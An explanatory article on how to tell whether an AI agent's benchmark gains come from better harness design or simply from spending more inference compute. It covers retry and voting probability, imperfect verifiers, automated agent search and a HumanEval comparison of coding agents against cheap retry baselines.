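# Crediting AI agent improvements when the accuracy was bought with more inference compute

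## How a change to an AI agent gets credited, and where compute enters

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, with tools and control code around it, to carry out a task such as fixing a bug or answering a research question. The harness, which some papers call the scaffold, is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory, the checks on the model's work and the code that decides what happens next. Developers can change an agent a good deal without changing the model, for example by rewording a prompt, adding a tool or having the model review its own draft. They then run the old and new versions on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the results, and usually keep the new version if it scores higher.

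A new version of an agent can score higher because its harness is better designed, or because it uses more compute on each task by reasoning for longer or trying more times. A developer who just wants the accuracy may be happy either way. But if the extra compute explains the gain, the old version would have scored about as well given the same compute, and the new prompt or review step deserves no credit.

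The crediting process is the procedure for deciding whether a change to an agent counts as an improvement. People or software compare the incumbent (the agent now in place) with the candidate (the changed version that might replace it).

### What a benchmark score counts

Language models handle text in tokens, chunks that are often a few characters long, and providers usually charge by the token. A model call is one request to the model together with its reply. A simple agent may make a single call per question, while an agent working on a large codebase makes many. An agent's inference budget is the limit on the tokens, calls, money or time it may use when it runs on one task. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), a critique of how researchers test agents, gives the example of SWE-Agent, a coding agent whose makers capped each run at $4, which buys hundreds of thousands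 of tokens.

Many benchmarks mark answers with a verifier, a check that accepts or rejects a solution. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the agent's code and compare its behaviour with what the task requires. Model output varies, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Testers therefore often run the agent several times per task and report either pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, or pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

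If an agent attempts each of ten tasks five times, and 25 of the 50 attempts succeed, spread over eight different tasks, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@5 is 80%. Changing the harness so that the agent can run the unit tests itself, try up to five times and submit whichever attempt passes would raise its score on a single submission from 50% to 80%, with the same model and prompts.

Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test of "an agent" as always being a test of the harness and model together. The result also depends on the inference compute budget, which is easy to leave out of the comparison. The guide's sample test for a coding agent logs turns, tool calls and total tokens, but lists them as metrics to track, separate from the graders that judge the work.

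### A crediting loop, step by step

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), handed the whole job of improving agents to software. Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, uses one language model, the meta-agent, to write other agents as short Python functions. Each function takes in a task, makes model calls and returns an answer. The loop goes like this:

1. The researchers fill an archive with a few hand-designed agents and their scores. One of these is chain-of-thought, which simply asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.
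2. The meta-agent gets the archive as part of its prompt, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code. It then revises the design twice, to make it more novel and to remove mistakes.
3. The software runs the new agent on a validation set, tasks set aside for comparing candidates. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets up to five chances to repair it.
4. The new agent goes into the archive with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

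The published pseudocode returns the whole archive without selecting one agent. In practice, people take the agent with the highest score. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) says that, across this family of methods, the meta-agent normally designs many agents and the user deploys one.

One of the tests was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds, with 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing. The meta-agent ran on GPT-4, and the agents it wrote ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The best of these agents solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent, which samples five chain-of-thought answers and combines them.

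Going by the code in the paper's appendix, the winning agent makes at most 41 calls per puzzle, while the hand-designed rival draws five answers. The agent writes five candidate programs and asks for a "human-like" comment on each, which takes ten calls. Three reviewers with different roles (efficiency, readability, simplicity) then assess each program, which takes 15 more. Up to three rounds of refinement per program add as many as 15, and one last call makes the final decision. The total can be lower because the agent drops any early draft that fails every example grid.

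### Why accuracy alone favours the bigger spender

No step of the loop takes cost into account. The prompt instructs the meta-agent to maximise the performance metrics with "interestingly new" agents, and the score measures only performance. Hu and colleagues list cost and latency among the things a search could optimise, but leave this to future work.

A decision rule that ignores cost still tends to favor expensive candidates. Suppose that a candidate's score is s = d + c, where d is what its design contributes and c is what its spending contributes, and that only s is observed. Picking the highest s tends to select both a high d and a high c. If d and c vary independently across candidates and follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is due to spending is, on average, Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(d)). If the standard deviation of c is twice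 that of d, spending accounts for four fifths of the lead. Real candidates won't fit this model exactly, because some designs exist to make use of more calls. But the tendency to favor expensive candidates only requires that candidates differ in how much they spend and that more spending helps on average.

The archive then feeds the drift back into the search. In the third round of the ARC run, a pattern appeared that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best, and Hu and colleagues report that later designs tended to build on it. The pattern may well be a good idea, but it also makes many more calls, and once it has scored well, the meta-agent's prompt includes it as an example of success. Costs can rise this way without anyone intending it, and El and colleagues found that agents from such searches cost more to run than the designs they started from.

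The same weakness exists when people assign the credit. Simply retrying raises accuracy, so Kapoor and colleagues argue that testers can't identify progress from accuracy alone, and that they should control for cost even if they only care about finding new ideas.

### Splitting an observed gain

Let A(h, b) be the accuracy of harness h with budget b per task. The incumbent is h with budget b, and the candidate is h′ with budget b′. The gain that a benchmark shows is A(h′, b′) − A(h, b). Subtracting and adding the same quantity, A(h, b′), splits it in two:

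A(h′, b′) − A(h, b) = [A(h′, b′) − A(h, b′)] + [A(h, b′) − A(h, b)]

The first bracket is the design gain, which remains when both agents have the candidate's budget. The second is the compute gain, which the old agent also achieves when given that budget. An ordinary comparison measures only A(h′, b′) and A(h, b), so separating the two gains takes an extra experiment to measure A(h, b′).

That experiment requires choosing how the incumbent will use the extra compute, because most agents stop when they have an answer, so raising the limit may change nothing. The method should be simple, since a clever one would amount to a new design. If a verifier is available, the incumbent can retry until an attempt passes. Otherwise, it can use majority voting, answering the same question several times and returning the most common answer. The matched-budget baseline is the incumbent run in such a way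 with the candidate's compute budget.

The baseline has to get the same feedback as the candidate, as well as the same inference budget. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask for comparisons "under matched feedback and inference budgets" in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, a study of automated harness search. If the candidate learns which of its attempts failed the unit tests, the baseline should learn this about its own attempts too. A baseline that has to choose among its attempts by voting, without test results, will score too low, and the difference will be wrongly credited to the candidate's design.

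In an invented example, an incumbent coding agent uses 10,000 tokens per task and solves 50 of 100 tasks. A candidate adds a planning step and a review step, uses 40,000 tokens per task and solves 62. The developers then let the incumbent make up to four attempts per task and use the unit tests to choose one. With this change, the incumbent solves 59.

| Agent | Tokens per task | Tasks solved (of 100) |
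|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, A(h, b) | 10,000 | 50 |
| Incumbent with up to four attempts, A(h, b′) | up to 40,000 | 59 |
| Candidate, A(h′, b′) | 40,000 | 62 |

The observed gain is 12 points, of which 9 are compute gain and 3 are design gain. If the incumbent had solved 64 with its four attempts, the design gain would have been −2, and planning and review would have been a worse use of the tokens than repeated attempts. If the candidate uses less compute than the incumbent, the compute gain will usually be zero or negative, and the design gain is then at least as large as the observed gain.

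One could instead do the split the other way round and compare both harnesses at the old budget b. This generally gives different numbers, since a design may help only when there is enough compute to run it. It is normally more sensible to compare at the larger budget, because the candidate got its score there and an agent that needs 41 calls can't run on five without becoming a different agent.

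The ADAS result on ARC has no measured A(h, b′) because the five-answer baseline was never run with 41 calls. Combining five answers instead of taking one raised the score from 6.0% to 8.0%, a difference well inside the error bars, so more voting might not have closed the gap. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, it raised the score from 28.0% to 28.2%, while the best discovered agent reached 53.4%, so it seems very unlikely that voting alone would have closed that gap. On ARC, though, the software can also check a program against the example grids, and the winning agent uses this check to rank its drafts. The obvious baseline would write 41 programs and submit one that reproduces the examples. Hu and colleagues report no such run, so it is unknown how much of the 5.7-point lead comes from the agent's design.

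### Two other ways to credit too much

Noise can inflate a credited gain even when both agents use the same amount of compute. In the invented example, the design gain was three tasks out of 100, but a score near 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points. In the model above, luck adds a third component to s, so picking the highest score partly selects for good luck. The ARC figure of 13.7% could be inflated this way, because Hu and colleagues used test-set accuracy to choose which agents to carry over to other models. It is the highest of some 25 noisy scores, and its confidence interval is about four points either way. El and colleagues list five sources of randomness in this kind of search, from variation in the model's output to the path the whole search takes. Running the winning agent again corrects for a lucky score.

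Overfitting is a different fault, in which the candidate has adapted to the benchmark's particular tasks and does worse on others. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks won't expose it, so the test needs tasks that weren't used in the search. In one of El and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the selected agents averaged 76.6% on the questions used for the search and 65.8% on held-out ones, where the best starting design got 62.8%. Luck and overfitting probably both contributed to the drop of nearly 11 points, and the search questions may also have been easier.

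An accuracy gain from extra compute passes both of these checks. It shows up again on a second run, and often on new tasks, because the agent really does solve more of them. Hu and colleagues take the success of their ADAS agents on other benchmarks as a sign of robust and general design. Their best agent from MGSM scored 69.5% on GSM8K, another set of maths problems, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. This is good evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from better design or more compute, because an agent that makes many calls per question also makes them on the new benchmark.

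## How repeated attempts raise accuracy without a better agent

Much of what extra calls do for accuracy follows from elementary probability. Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a perfect verifier accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

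1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a probability p = 0.3 of succeeding on each attempt, allowing it up to five attempts raises its success rate from 30% to 83%, though the agent is no better than before. The bill is less than five times as large because the agent can stop at its first success. With a limit of k attempts, it makes (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p attempts on average, or 2.8 here.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

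That formula holds for a single task, but the tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty. If half of them have p = 0.6 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.3, but five attempts solve 99% of the first half and none of the second, or just under 50% overall. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so applying it to the average success rate overstates the gain from retrying whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Testers have to calculate the chance of solving each task within k attempts and then average those chances.

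They don't know p for each task either, and have to estimate it from samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, an early large study of repeated sampling, generated N samples per task, counted the correct ones (cᵢ for task i) and computed

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (N − cᵢ choose k) / (N choose k)]

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. Putting the observed rate cᵢ/N into the retry formula would underestimate accuracy on average, because the observed rate is noisy and the formula's curve flattens as the rate rises.

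In one test, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, worked as an agent with a fixed set of tools for navigating and editing code. It was run on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub. A single attempt, meaning a whole run with many turns, solved 15.9% of the issues. With five attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 29.6% of them, and with 250 attempts, at least one succeeded on 56%. If all the issues had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved 58% and 250 would have solved nearly all of them.

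The growth is slow but fairly regular. Brown and colleagues found that pass@k often follows exp(a·k^b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A curve of this form through the results for 1 and 250 attempts gives about 27% at five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%. Retrying does not always help. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000, while every model in the older Pythia family stayed at zero.

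Brown and colleagues present the 56% as beating the best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite, which scored 43% at the time. The comparison is generous because the 56% counts an issue as solved if any of 250 patches passes the benchmark's own tests, while an agent in ordinary use has to submit one patch, usually without access to those tests. The tests were also inconsistent for 11.3% of the issues, so the same patch could pass on one run and fail on the next, and more attempts meant more chances of a lucky pass. Removing those issues gave similar results, though, so these lucky passes can't explain much of the rise.

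### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Now let the verifier make mistakes. Let f be the probability that it accepts a wrong solution, and assume it still accepts every correct one. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability p, wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f, and rejected with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The agent tries again only after a rejection. More attempts therefore make it more likely to submit something, but they don't change the mix of right and wrong among its submissions for that task. With unlimited attempts, accuracy approaches

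p / (p + (1 − p)f)

For p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this ceiling is 81%. With five attempts, the agent makes a correct submission 73% of the time, a wrong one 17% of the time, and none the remaining 10%. If the developers score the agent with the same tests it retried against, they will count the wrong submissions as correct and report 90%.

If the matched-budget baseline filters its attempts with the same tests used for scoring, it can look better than it is, and a candidate agent may then not get credit for a real design gain. It is safer to let both agents filter with one set of tests and to score them with another.

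The problem is worse when tasks vary in difficulty. On a task the agent can never solve (p = 0), every solution that passes the check is wrong. If each wrong solution has a 10% chance of passing (f = 0.1), the agent submits a wrong answer to such a task 10% of the time with one attempt, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. Easy tasks tend to be submitted in the first few attempts, so later attempts go increasingly to hard tasks and a growing share of the new submissions is wrong.

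Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often an imperfect verifier accepts wrong programs. Their verifier was the unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks whose tests are rather limited. They then checked the accepted programs against HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

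Weaker models produced such false positives at a higher rate. In many cases, a weaker model could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because its accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues put 58% of the tasks in an easy group with p = 0.87 and 42% in a hard group with p = 0.13, and the tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. Under the formula above, these values give a ceiling of about 72%, compared with 56% for a single attempt and the 100% that a perfect verifier would allow.

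They also penalized wrong submissions. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even with free compute. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. The best limit varied a lot between models, and for the Code Llama family it was much higher when the penalty was low. These models are old, and the original HumanEval tests are easy to pass by accident, so the numbers probably don't carry over to current coding agents. The ceiling still applies to any agent that keeps retrying against a verifier with f above zero.

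### Voting

Many tasks have no verifier at all, and the agent has to choose among its own attempts. With two possible answers and an odd number of votes n, the majority is right with probability

Σ (n choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over all j greater than n/2

If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote over five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the vote is right only 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. As the number of attempts grows, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

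Accuracy on a benchmark that contains both kinds of task can therefore rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose that half of the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.4. Accuracy is 65.0% with one vote, 66.2% with three, 65.4% with five and about 58% with 25, and it approaches 50% with more. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need? (2024)* reports this rise and fall in experiments with voting systems and likewise attributes it to extra calls helping on easy questions and hurting on difficult ones.

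When there are more than two possible answers, the usual rule is a plurality vote, where the most common answer wins even without a majority. With enough attempts, a correct answer that turns up 40% of the time will win if three wrong answers turn up 20% of the time each, but lose if a single wrong answer turns up 50% of the time. So voting helps when the model's errors are scattered, but makes a wrong result more likely when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the correct one.

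*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) popularized sampling many chains of reasoning per question and keeping the most common final answer. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, using the same model and prompt. A 17.9-point gain from a harness change would look like a breakthrough, but this one came only from sampling more answers and counting them. The method needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct patches to a codebase are rarely identical, so a plain vote is of little use for choosing among patches.

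The gains from voting also level off quickly. On MATH, a harder set of maths problems, Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried to pick the right answer by voting, by taking the sample that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rated highest, and by combining the two. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Correct answers that appear only after thousands of samples are rare, and voting picks the most common answer.

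### Letting the model choose

An agent can also judge its own attempts. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested this with about 500 long tasks from seven existing benchmarks, covering search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised pass@k by roughly 50% in relative terms. They then looked at how much of this the agents could keep when they had to commit to an answer:

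- In self-choice, the model judged each attempt right or wrong on its own.
- In pairwise comparison, it compared two attempts at a time and kept the better one, so that four attempts needed three comparisons.
- They also tried majority voting.

All of the selection methods fell short of pass@k, and in some cases results got worse as attempts were added. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally gave worse results than letting the models judge their own work. The self-choice figures measure how often a model recognises its correct attempts, not how often it would submit a correct answer. Pairwise comparison ends with one submission, so it is the better guide to what a user would get.

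*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Extra compute could improve agents, and list-wise selection, which considers the candidate answers together, worked best among the selection methods tested. The two findings are compatible, since a selection method can beat a single attempt and still miss many of the correct solutions in the pool. Under matched feedback, pass@4 is therefore too strict a baseline for an agent that has to submit one answer without a verifier. A harness change that makes an agent better at choosing may deserve credit, because it solves a problem that more sampling doesn't.

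Relying on pass@k can also hide an improvement. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 500 maths problems to compare Qwen2.5-7B with a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The original model trailed under all 24 sampling settings with up to four samples, but with 16 samples it matched or beat the trained version's pass@k under 13 of them. Someone who looked only at pass@16 might conclude that the training had achieved little, although it helps a user who takes the first answer.

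### Where the same purchase hides in an agent change

Developers rarely describe a change as "more attempts". They add a reviewer or a planning step, which also uses more compute. For most such changes, there is a simple way to give the old agent a similar amount of compute.

| Change | Where the extra compute goes | Plain alternative at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | More tokens before each answer or action | Several shorter answers and a vote |
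| Higher turn limit | More steps before the agent must stop | Fresh restarts under the old limit |
| Reflection rounds | A critique and a new draft each time | Independent drafts |
| Sub-agents | Several model contexts, plus the messages between them | Several runs of the single agent |
| Self-checks | Calls that judge a draft, often followed by a retry | Retries filtered by the same check |
| Larger model | More computation for every token | More samples from the smaller model |

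These alternatives can differ widely in how much accuracy they add for the same compute. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared revising an answer with sampling new ones on the MATH benchmark. Revision tended to work better on easier problems, where the initial answer was often nearly right, while harder problems benefited more from independent attempts or a search over different approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty took about a quarter of the compute to match the accuracy of sampling many answers and taking the one that a learned verifier scored highest.

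That would count as a design gain, since it gets more out of each token. However, Snell and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question from 2,048 samples and left the compute for those samples out of the comparison, so the fourfold saving assumes that estimating difficulty takes no compute. They acknowledge this and suggest that a deployed system could reuse the same samples for its search.

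Raising an agent's turn limit does not always raise its accuracy. Li and colleagues made agents continue until they had used a set amount of context, and restarted them from scratch for each larger amount. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, but for some agents it fluctuated or fell from the start. Qwen3-235B improved on search tasks up to about 112,000 tokens of context, with no reliable gain at 128,000. Feedback from GPT-5 raised the scores, but they still eventually declined. A developer who builds the matched-budget baseline by telling the incumbent agent to keep working may therefore get a weak baseline, and would often get a stronger one by restarting the agent.

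Voting on every action can also waste compute. In *Don't Overthink It*, Sethi (2026) ran a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with one, four and eight votes per decision. On 50 GSM8K problems, accuracy was 78%, 82% and 84%, so eight votes solved only three more problems than one. In MiniHouse, a text game about moving household objects, accuracy was 36.7% at all three settings, while calls per task rose from about 6 to 47. Sethi attributes this to the model's limited planning ability. He built the game himself and it has only 30 tasks, so the result is mainly an example of an agent that makes about eight times as many calls without becoming more accurate.

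A planning stage is harder to classify. In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave coding agents limits of 12,000 and 24,000 tokens per task on 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench. Agents that went straight to work solved 59.6% under both limits. Agents that had to plan before they could see the bug report solved 36.2% under the lower limit and 51.2% under the higher one, largely because planning left too few tokens for the work under the lower limit. In separate runs where the planner could see the report, planning scored about 10 percentage points below direct work at 12,000 tokens. At 24,000 tokens, it reached 82.5%, which was 29.6 points above direct work.

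Planning may not account for all of the 29.6-point gain, even though both agents had the same limit. In the runs that compared the two limits, the direct agent used far less than its allowance, so it could have used the remainder for a second attempt. Its success rate in this comparison was 52.9%, so two attempts and a perfect verifier would give at most 1 − 0.471² = 78%, and less if the tasks differ in difficulty. Because that is below 82.5%, some of the gain probably comes from the plan. Three attempts could reach at most 90%, enough to cover the gap, but only under assumptions that favour retrying. The comparison had only 40 tasks, 35 of them from a single codebase, which is too little evidence to divide the gain precisely between planning and retrying.

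Moving to a larger model adds compute less visibly, because the number of tokens may not change. In Brown and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, and one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek result again relied on the benchmark's own tests to identify successful attempts. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM? (2025)* reports that a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 maths problems when extra compute was used in a well-chosen way. Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra samples could outperform one about 14 times its size on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest questions, however, extra samples helped very little, and using the compute to train a larger model worked better.

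How much credit a candidate agent gets depends on which simple method the incumbent uses to spend extra compute. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared well-known methods across eight open models and four reasoning datasets and found that none was best everywhere. For a given type of model, the accuracy of the best method kept rising with the compute budget. A developer who tries only voting, on a task where voting is weak, will underestimate the gain from extra compute. It's sensible to try two or three simple methods on a validation set and use the best one for the incumbent.

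## Complex coding agents against retry baselines on HumanEval

In April 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tested three published coding agents against plain models that could try again after a failure. As far as they knew, no paper proposing such an agent had made this comparison on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems from the previous section. Each of its 164 problems describes a function to write, usually with a few example tests, and a separate set of tests determines the score. Three problems originally had no example tests, so Kapoor and colleagues used a modified version of HumanEval that adds them.

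### The agents and the baselines

Two of the agents, LDB and LATS, came from a public HumanEval leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues added Reflexion because of its reported accuracy of 91%, and left out the leaderboard's top agent, AgentCoder, because they found no link to its code. All three agents run the code they write and respond when it fails a test:

- Reflexion has the model write down why its code was wrong and then produce a new version, for at most two rounds.
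- LDB passes the failing program to a debugging model, which may differ from the model that wrote it, for at most ten rounds.
- LATS treats candidate programs as branches of a tree and explores alternatives, for at most eight rounds with three new branches at a time.

Reflexion and LATS also have the model write extra tests of its own.

The baselines have no step for reflecting or debugging, but they use the same example tests. The simplest, retry, works like this:

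1. Send the model the problem and its example tests, with the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) at zero.
2. Run the code on the example tests and submit it if it passes them all.
3. Otherwise, send the same prompt again, up to five attempts in total.

A repeat can succeed because these models' outputs vary a little even at temperature zero. Warming follows the same steps but raises the temperature to make later attempts more varied, using 0 for the first attempt, 0.3 for the next two and 0.5 for the last two. Escalation switches models after each failure, from Llama-3 8B to GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4.

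None of the baselines shows the model its failed code or the error message, so an agent that learns something useful from its mistakes should beat them.

### Accuracy and cost

Kapoor and colleagues ran each agent five times. The table shows the mean cost of running all 164 problems and the mean accuracy, with the lowest and highest of the five runs in brackets. The last two columns come from a repeat with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For LDB, the first name is the source of the code and the second is the debugger. A single name means one model did both jobs.

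| Agent | Cost, $ | Accuracy, % | Cost, $ (June 2023 models) | Accuracy, % (June 2023 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 0.05 (0.05–0.05) | 73.9 (72.0–76.2) | 0.04 | 75.2 |
| Escalation | 0.27 (0.25–0.28) | 85.0 (84.1–85.4) | 0.42 | 87.6 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 0.63 (0.56–0.77) | 80.2 (78.7–82.9) | 0.68 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4, one call | 1.93 (1.91–1.95) | 89.6 (87.8–90.9) | 2.94 | 86.5 |
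| LDB (GPT-4, GPT-3.5) | 2.19 (2.14–2.25) | 91.0 (89.0–92.1) | 3.20 | 88.7 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 2.45 (2.36–2.54) | 93.2 (92.1–93.9) | 3.88 | 90.6 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 2.51 (2.46–2.56) | 92.0 (91.4–92.7) | 3.95 | 88.8 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 3.90 (3.76–4.13) | 87.8 (86.0–90.9) | 8.29 | 80.2 |
| LDB (Reflexion, GPT-3.5) | 4.19 (3.98–4.37) | 88.9 (86.6–91.5) | 8.71 | 86.7 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 6.36 (5.11–7.08) | 93.3 (92.1–94.5) | 9.31 | 91.2 |
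| LDB (Reflexion, GPT-4) | 7.26 (6.19–9.63) | 92.9 (91.5–95.1) | 18.01 | 90.5 |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 9.49 (8.94–9.89) | 80.4 (78.7–83.5) | 8.97 | 77.4 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 134.50 (123.98–147.13) | 88.0 (82.3–91.5) | 360.02 | 83.5 |

The best complex agent was LDB with GPT-4 in both roles, a combination the original LDB paper never tested. It beat a single GPT-4 call by 3.7 points. Warming beat the same call by 3.6 points at less than half of LDB's cost, so nearly all of LDB's improvement looks like compute gain. The 0.1-point difference between the two agents is about a sixth of one problem.

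Reflexion and LATS showed no accuracy gain to divide between agent design and extra inference compute. On GPT-4, both scored slightly below one plain call to the same model, and in the repeat LATS trailed it by 3 points and Reflexion by more than 6. The tests these agents write for themselves may partly explain the lower scores, since a wrong test can make an agent discard correct code, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

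Reflexion cost 59% more than warming, and LATS on GPT-4 cost 55 times as much as warming. Kapoor and colleagues also report that LDB cost over 50% more than warming, which is true of most LDB versions that use GPT-4. The exception uses GPT-4 to write code and GPT-3.5 to debug it. It cost $2.19 and was 2.2 points less accurate than warming. Warming cost only 27% more than a single call, even though it allows five attempts, because most problems are solved on the first attempt.

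Escalation was more accurate than LDB on GPT-3.5 at less than half the cost. It was less accurate than a single GPT-4 call, even though GPT-4 gets the last try. This is because wrong code from a cheaper model sometimes passes the example tests, so the problem never reaches GPT-4. In the repeat, escalation was slightly more accurate than a GPT-4 call at about a seventh of the price.

The repeat used older models to check for contamination, since newer models are more likely to have seen HumanEval problems in training. Nearly every GPT-4 agent was less accurate and more expensive with the older models, but the warming baseline still came within 0.6 points of the best LDB version for well under half the cost.

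The brackets in the table understate the uncertainty because they cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same 164 problems. A different set of the same size would also shift the scores, and an accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about two points. Comparing agents on the same problems removes some of that error, but the experiment still can't rule out a small gain from LDB's design.

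Kapoor and colleagues also found that many published accuracies were higher than the best of their own five runs, and that some published baselines were lower than their worst. Both discrepancies exaggerated the agents' advantage over the baselines. The LATS evaluation had used only some of HumanEval's tests, which raised its accuracy by 3 points on average. Such faults are hard to detect without rerunning the agents, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) later offered shared infrastructure for doing so.

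Kapoor and colleagues also measured running time by adding up the duration of an agent's model calls. LATS on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 stood out, taking more than two hours on some problems. One problem was still running after five hours, which is very unlikely to happen with a baseline limited to five calls. Kapoor and colleagues marked that problem as a failure and left its time and cost out of the totals, so the $8.97 in the table is too low. The LATS developers had dropped the same problem from their own evaluation.

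### Building a Pareto frontier

Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost and looked for the Pareto frontier, the agents that are more accurate than every cheaper agent. On the mean results with the newer models, six agents are on the frontier: one GPT-3.5 call, escalation, one GPT-4 call, LDB (GPT-4, GPT-3.5), warming and LDB (GPT-4).

Two of these six are still poor choices. Suppose that a developer has agents A and B, and for each task uses A with probability q and B otherwise. Over many tasks, the average results are

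cost = q · cost(A) + (1 − q) · cost(B)

accuracy = q · accuracy(A) + (1 − q) · accuracy(B)

As q goes from 0 to 1, the result moves along the straight line between the two agents on the plot. Anyone who has both agents can reach any point on that line by choosing between them at random, so an agent below the line is no improvement over mixing the two.

Calling GPT-4 once per problem costs $1.93 for the whole benchmark and scores 89.6%. Sending a random 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost the same, but the expected score is 91.2%. A similar mixture that costs as much as LDB (GPT-4, GPT-3.5) would score 92.2%, compared with LDB's 91.0%.

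This is why Kapoor and colleagues use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Its upper edge joins the agents that no mixture of agents can beat at the same cost. Four agents are on that edge: one GPT-3.5 call, escalation, warming and LDB (GPT-4).

LDB stays on the edge by 0.1 points, which could easily be noise. The cost of each additional problem solved is more informative. It is about 16 cents when moving from escalation to warming and about $24 when moving from warming to LDB, if LDB's gain is real at all.

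The argument only covers averages. A random mixture won't help someone with a strict spending limit on each task, because some tasks will still go to the more expensive agent. The mixture is still a useful check on a new design, which should at least do better than choosing randomly between two existing agents.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that high HumanEval scores weren't evidence that reflection, debugging or tree search worked, since repeated calls could reach the same scores. It doesn't show that these techniques are useless. In their 2024 preprint, Kapoor and colleagues said it was an open question whether they help, and suggested that they might on harder programming tasks such as SWE-bench.

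The 2025 journal version has softer wording still, with a heading about a lack of evidence changed to one about a lack of clarity over the source of the gains. It also includes a new counterexample: OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, outperformed GPT-4o with retry and reflection even after accounting for inference compute. That gain came from training the model, so it can't be credited to a harness.

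HumanEval also suits retrying unusually well. Each problem comes with tests that the agent may run before it submits, so the baselines have an easy way to check their answers. Without these tests, neither retry nor warming would have a signal for when to stop. The agents in the experiment relied on the tests too, so the comparison is fair, but we can infer little from it about tasks where answers can't be checked.

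The problems were also easy for GPT-4. It left only about 17 of the 164 unsolved with one call and 11 with warming, so even a much better debugger would have had little room to improve the score. Both the models and the problems are old by 2026 standards, and the dollar figures are mainly useful as ratios.

On GPT-3.5, LDB raised accuracy from 73.9% to 80.2% and LATS raised it to 80.4%, larger gains than any agent achieved on GPT-4. But Kapoor and colleagues ran the retry and warming baselines only on GPT-4. The $0.63 spent on LDB would have paid for about a dozen GPT-3.5 attempts at every problem, but there is no result for that baseline.

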